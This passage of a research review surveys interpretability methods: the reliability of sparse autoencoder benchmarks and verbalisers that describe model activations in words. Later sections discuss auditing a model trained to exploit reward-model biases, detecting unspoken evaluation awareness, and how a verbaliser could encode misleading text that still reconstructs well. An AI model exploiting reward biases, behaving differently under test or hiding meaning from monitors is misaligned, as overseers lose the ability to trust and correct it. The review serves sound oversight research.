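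Some of the tests are weak. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. Two of them, which delete features and measure the effect on probes, gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they had trained, at least when the tests deleted 500 features.

Chanin also repeated each test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. For one-feature probing on SAEBench's original five datasets, two single runs had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable. Korznikov and colleagues found a smaller difference, 0.03, between their trained and frozen autoencoders, although they averaged three runs. The most reliable test Chanin examined was a version with 113 datasets, which had a threshold of 0.004, but it too separated variants of one design poorly.

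Label scores can also miss a feature's failure to activate on relevant text, because they mostly compare passages that activate the feature with unrelated ones. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new passages similar to those that activated a feature. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new passages does not explain these failures, since human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

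The sparsity penalty is one known reason a feature can fail to activate on text that fits its label. If a dictionary has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, activating only the algebra feature on a passage about algebra incurs a smaller penalty than activating both. The mathematics feature then misses algebra, an exception not included in its label. A feature labelled "false statements" might likewise stay inactive on false statements about cities because a more specific feature covers them. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew.

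### Results that separate trained features from random ones

A harder task can reveal differences that the usual benchmarks miss. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used features to match the same item across two notations, such as a mathematical problem written for two proof-checking programs. They described each item by its feature strengths, gave rare features more weight and ranked the candidates by similarity. Each item scores 1 if the right match comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on. The table shows the average score on three tasks that start from the proof language Lean 4, using Gemma-2-9B.

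| Target notation | Raw activations | Random dictionary | Trained features | Trained features, no rarity weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.961 | 0.882 |
| HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.349 | 0.898 | 0.493 |
| Metamath | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.661 | 0.095 |

The random dictionary had the same size, sparsity and rarity weights as the trained one, yet it did worse than the raw activations on every task in the study. The trained features had a large advantage where the notations look very different, but only a small one for Isabelle, whose statements resemble Lean's. Without the rarity weights, the trained features scored below the raw activations in all three tasks. The study shows that trained features capture meaning that random directions do not. It did not test whether Gemma uses these features, or compare them with the partly trained dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues,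 which would be a stronger baseline.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether autoencoder features reappear when training starts from different random weights. The researchers trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations and counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the feature labels could still score highly. Both networks processed text, so regularities in the text alone cannot explain the trained network's stable features.

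This test should also catch the soft-frozen decoder. If two runs each pulled a direction as far towards the same concept as the soft-frozen decoder allows, the two directions would have a cosine of only about 0.36, because their random parts would be unrelated. Korznikov and colleagues suggested that ordinary autoencoders barely move from their random starting directions, based on the first tenth of training in a different model. In GPT-2, at least, more than half of the features must have moved a long way, because they reappeared from other starting points.

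Gerasimov and colleagues also found that deleting stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio to allow for how rarely unstable features are active. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones.

An unstable feature can still reflect real structure in the network. Although the individual directions changed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a direction in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. In such a case the structure is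 real, but a label on any one direction describes something that depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights.

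## Decoders that answer in words

A verbaliser is a language model that writes a new description of each activation, rather than using one fixed label for each feature direction. It can therefore describe properties for which nobody has trained a probe or found a feature, but its fluent answers may have no basis in the activation.

### Three kinds of verbaliser

The simplest kind of decoder needs no training. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs a model (the verbaliser) on a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and replaces one of its activations with an activation from the model under study (the target). The verbaliser then continues the prompt. If the two are different models, the researcher first has to train a map from the target's activations to the verbaliser's.

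Latent interpretation tuning, by Pan and colleagues, trains the verbaliser to answer questions about a target model's activations. The researchers know the right answers because they gave the target its instructions, for example to talk about quantum mechanics. The method gives the verbaliser one layer's activations at every token position, whereas Patchscopes uses a single activation.

Activation oracles add further training tasks, such as yes-or-no classification and predicting the words before or after an activation. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". If r is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and h is the target's, the method replaces r with

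r + ‖r‖ h/‖h‖

The added vector is always as long as r, so the oracle can read activations of any size.

All this training needs questions with known answers, which exist only for some kinds of content. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without them. A verbaliser writes a text z about an activation h, and a second model, the reconstructor R, has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average squared error

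L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations and the texts written about them. Researchers usually report the share of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where V is the error from always guessing the average activation.

Both models start as copies of the target. The verbaliser wrote nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries by another model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read the text. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning then raised the share to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding texts that led to accurate reconstructions, whether or not the texts were true.

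### Where a correct answer can come from

Suppose a researcher gives a verbaliser the activation at the full stop of "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", asks whether the statement is true and gets the answer "no". The verbaliser may have read the target model's own judgement that the statement is false. But language models are almost always injective, so the activation also contains the statement itself. The verbaliser could recover the words "Denver" and "Vietnam", which researchers call text inversion, and then use its own knowledge of geography. It could also answer "no" by default. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles based on Qwen often do this. On one test for flattery, an oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, although the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

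Only the first route shows the researcher what the target computed. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether common benchmarks can distinguish that route from the others. These benchmarks ask for simple facts, such as the currency of a country the target has just read about. Li and colleagues used Llama 3 as both target and verbaliser, and compared the verbalisers with the same model given the text and the question but no activations. Over six kinds of fact, this text-only baseline averaged 0.64, as did the verbaliser trained with latent interpretation tuning, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral, another small model, the baseline averaged 0.68, the trained verbaliser 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

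To check whether text inversion was feasible, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama 3's layer 15 activations. They then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama 3 and asked it the benchmark questions. Its scores on the six kinds of fact again average 0.64. Reconstructions from a single activation were much worse, but Llama 3 could still answer many questions correctly from them. A high score on these benchmarks therefore cannot show that the trained verbaliser reads anything beyond the input text, although these results don't prove that it works by inverting the text.

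### Facts about invented people

Li and colleagues then tested the verbalisers on facts that only the target had been trained on. They invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes were typical for someone with the person's name. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table shows how often each method named the right country.

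| What the target had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without the shuffled version, the 0.72 would look like a successful readout. A verbaliser can score well in the first row by recovering the name and guessing a likely country, but that does not work in the second. When the verbalisers read the target with shuffled knowledge, their answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

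The drop to 0.03 could also have happened because the target did not retrieve these people's countries in the first 15 layers, the only ones the verbalisers read. The target could answer questions about these people, but the activations from those layers would not have contained the answer. The 0.72 would still be spurious, since the verbaliser answered confidently either way.

The last experiment reversed the roles. The verbaliser had learned about the made-up people and the target had not, so a faithful verbaliser should have scored zero. Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50 on the six attributes, and the trained verbaliser between 0.12 and 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that verbalisers report their own knowledge.

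Guessing could explain much of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. Patchscopes also has many chances to be right, because it inserts the activation at each of the verbaliser's layers in turn and counts a success if any of the outputs contains the answer. With ten equally common values, five different guesses would be right half the time. Li and colleagues suspect that such lucky hits explain Patchscopes' scores of 0.24 and 0.27 on favourite sports and games in the shuffled version. The trained verbaliser averaged 0.27. It gives only one answer, so guessing would score about 0.10, or more if some values were more common than others or an attribute had fewer than ten values.

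The experiment therefore does not show whether the verbaliser recalled facts about each person or had only learned which answers were possible. The difference matters little to anyone relying on a verbaliser. When the target had learned the facts too, the trained verbaliser averaged 0.24, so readers could not tell from its score whether the target knew anything.

### The same text in different models

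A cleaner test keeps the text and the verbaliser fixed and changes only the model being read. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word was "moon" for one copy, "ship" for another and "snow" for the third. They read the copies with the verbalisers that Anthropic had released for the original models.

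They then gave all three copies the same prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the words. The verbaliser named a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion would have produced the same answer for all three copies, because the prompts were identical. The verbaliser had never encountered the secrets, so its own knowledge would also have produced the same answer for all three. The words must have come from changes that fine-tuning made to the target's activations.

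This is the best evidence that verbalisers can read more than the input, though it is an easy case. The models had learned to make a single word relevant to whole conversations, whereas a judgement about one statement might only slightly affect a few activations. The same design would work for the Denver example. A researcher could fine-tune a copy of the target model until it treats Denver as a Vietnamese city, show the statement to both versions, and check whether an unchanged verbaliser gives different answers.

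An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues lacked this separation. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Part of its training data described these biases in a fictitious Oxford study. AI agents with access to a natural language autoencoder could identify the root of the behaviour without seeing the training data, and the verbaliser's texts sometimes named the study. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the audited model, so the name may have come from the verbaliser's own weights rather than from the activation it was given. Finding the name is still useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence about what a particular activation contains.

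### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the autoencoders' texts with the input and found many false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while the texts became more useful for predicting facts about the input and the model's behaviour. Broad claims about a passage's theme were right more often than specific ones. For example, the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 identified the subject of a passage on Korean historical records but mentioned a chronicle that the passage did not name.

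Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the texts for recurring themes and checking any conclusion by another method.

They could check only claims about the input. People use verbalisers to find out what a model is planning or suspects, and claims about that can't be checked against the text.

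### Steering with an edited description

One way to test such a claim is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour follows. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and usually ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. With Δ as the difference between the two reconstructions, they replaced the activation h at the line break with

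h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. If α was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and the steering succeeded about half the time. Some of the new endings were garbled. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction outright had no effect on this model.

The vector might have just made any word related to mice more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to name a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description at the end of the formula, replacing only the words about rewarding even numbers with words about penalising them. The resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did. They caution that the behaviour is brittle and that they could not reproduce it through the public interface.

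Successful steering shows that the edited words correspond to a direction that can influence the model, but it does not confirm the rest of the text. For example, the same description of the poem contained invented quotations.

### Readings of evaluation awareness

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Since nobody can observe what the model believes, they checked whether three manipulations moved the readings as expected:

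- **Tests and real use.** The share of flagged transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Among 50 real coding sessions, two were flagged.
- **Steering.** Adding a vector for "this is a test" raised the readings on all six evaluations in the experiment, and subtracting it lowered them.
- **Realism.** Rewriting the prompts to look more like ordinary requests lowered the readings or left them unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

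The first and third manipulations change the text, so a verbaliser that recovered the text and then worked out for itself that it was a test would produce the same pattern. Some descriptions named the benchmark, and both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. Steering is better evidence because the prompt stays the same. It shows that the verbaliser can detect a testing signal that researchers add to the activations, but not that the same signal caused the readings in unsteered transcripts.

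Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness, but they recommend it only for comparing conditions, because a reading of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. Comparing conditions is a reasonable use, but attributing the suspicion to the target rather than the verbaliser would require a comparison like the one with secret words, in which the same transcript produces different readings from different models.

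### Why good reconstructions tolerate false claims

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the text is truthful. If the verbaliser swapped "true" and "false" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation, every reconstruction would stay the same but the text would mislead its readers.

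Such private codes do develop in small artificial settings. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained autoencoders on stories and market scenes built from templates, where the true content of each activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor learned to rely on false wording. A second reconstructor, which had not been trained on the autoencoder's texts, made little use of that wording.

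Released autoencoders seem to write mostly in plain English. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstructions of Claude's activations. Denamganaï found that the reconstructor from an autoencoder for Gemma worked as well as Qwen's own reconstructor on texts about Qwen's activations. On texts about Gemma's activations, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's in one of two tests.

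Their false claims have a simpler cause, which is that the reconstruction hardly depends on details. Dingeto took texts from the autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and rebuilt the activation. The change made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, since the method also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. Linear probes likewise recovered the gist of a passage about three times as well as its specific facts. If the activation contains little about a detail, the verbaliser can invent one while barely lowering its reward.

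### Rewarding a distribution instead of a point

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained autoencoders for three open models. Confabulation increased as the reconstructions improved, whereas Anthropic had found a constant rate. By the end of training, the input contradicted or did not support 78% to 84% of the claims. The figure was 76% to 93% for four autoencoders released by Anthropic. This measure may be too harsh on claims about what the model is about to write, since the preceding text often cannot confirm them.

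Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss, which is computed on a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The text "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but the remaining two still average to zero. Any unit vector the reconstructor outputs has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the text. The verbaliser therefore gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

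Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text together with a noisy copy of the activation. The reconstructor has to remove the noise, and the verbaliser earns a reward if its text helps. In the example, a noisy copy of (1, 0) might be about equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the word "horizontal" would show that the original was (1, 0). The table gives results for both methods as percentages. The usefulness column shows how often a judge that saw only the text could answer questions about the input.

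| Target | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Usefulness, standard | Usefulness, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

The texts contained less confabulation and were no less useful, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The new reward does not penalise falsehood either. Lek and colleagues note that unsupported wording can still raise the reward if it helps to predict the activation.

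### Text that a reader can inspect

An activation oracle reads the activation and answers the question in one step, so when an answer is wrong, it is unclear whether the reading or the answering failed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the task between two models. One reconstructs the input text from the activation without seeing any question, and the other answers questions from the reconstruction. Zhao, He and colleagues trained the first model to favour reconstructions that preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers of the original. The method scored up to 17.1 percentage points higher than the best earlier verbaliser on gist and up to 9.3 points higher on details.

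The method's stated goal is text inversion, which is otherwise a confounder. It measures how much of the input an activation preserves, and an auditor can compare the reconstruction with the original. Because it is trained to reconstruct the input, it is not designed to reveal what the model concluded from that input. In the configuration with the largest gains, training also made more than a third of the reconstructions highly repetitive.

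### Training the target to be readable

Dingeto changes the target instead of the verbaliser. His method, RECAP, adds linear probes during the target's training and rewards the target for keeping chosen content readable to them. He applied it to Pythia-160M with a set of 64 words, so that probes could detect from an activation which of these words had appeared in the recent text. Any decline in the model's language prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

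A new verbaliser trained on this model mentioned correct words 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary copy. Probes could also check the verbaliser's claims, which was the larger benefit. Probes not used in training ranked its true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.82 for the ordinary copy. Dingeto also replaced true words in the verbaliser's text with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The score lost most of its ability to detect the false words, while the probes still reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 (about chance) on the ordinary copy.

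These probes are more trustworthy than a truth probe because anyone can check whether a word occurred in a text. If a researcher used RECAP to make truth readable, the training labels would still correlate with common belief, and the target might learn to make that readable instead. The method also covers only content that someone chose in advance, and further training erodes its effect unless the probes stay in place. Readable content can also have little effect on the model's behaviour, which barely changed when Dingeto replaced the activations that contained it.

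### Controls for a verbal readout

A verbaliser should first beat a model that sees the text but no activations. Bauer and colleagues design their training questions to be hard to answer from text alone. They split a model's written reasoning in two and ask the verbaliser about the second part, giving it only activations from the first. A model that reads the text of the first part might still predict the second, so the text-only comparison remains necessary.

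The verbaliser should also do worse when it receives the wrong activation. Denamganaï gave a judge a true account of a conversation, together with false versions that changed one or two claims, and asked it to pick the true one with the help of the autoencoder's description. To find out how much the accounts gave away by themselves, he repeated the test with the description of a different conversation. He reports the gain

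(score − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the score with the wrong description. For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma the gain was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better at indicating which of several conversations they came from, so they contained the subject but few of the details.

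Facts stated in a conversation can be read without a verbaliser, so Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions of the activations could show that a hint had caused the model's answer, which only the model's processing could settle. The model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Without the hint, it had chosen a different answer in some cases and the same answer in others, but the transcripts looked alike. A judge that knew the right answers could have scored well by attributing every wrong answer to the hint, so he also scored separately the questions on which every hint was wrong. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges that read them recovered little about its influence.

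Individual claims also need checking, and one way is to sample several answers and see whether they agree. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a model's secret word, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. They then sampled ten answers and kept a word only if at least eight agreed. This kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of the answers in those cases were correct. Agreement removes random errors but not systematic ones, since a verbaliser that always infers a person's country from their name will give the same answer every time, even when it is wrong. Another check is to reword the question. Simple changes of wording shifted scores by about ten percentage points in oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained.

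A verbaliser's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether an activation contains a concept and whether an oracle can put it into words. In the experiment with hints, the concept was present but the oracle did not report it. A researcher who looks for deception and finds no mention of it should therefore also train a probe on the same activations.
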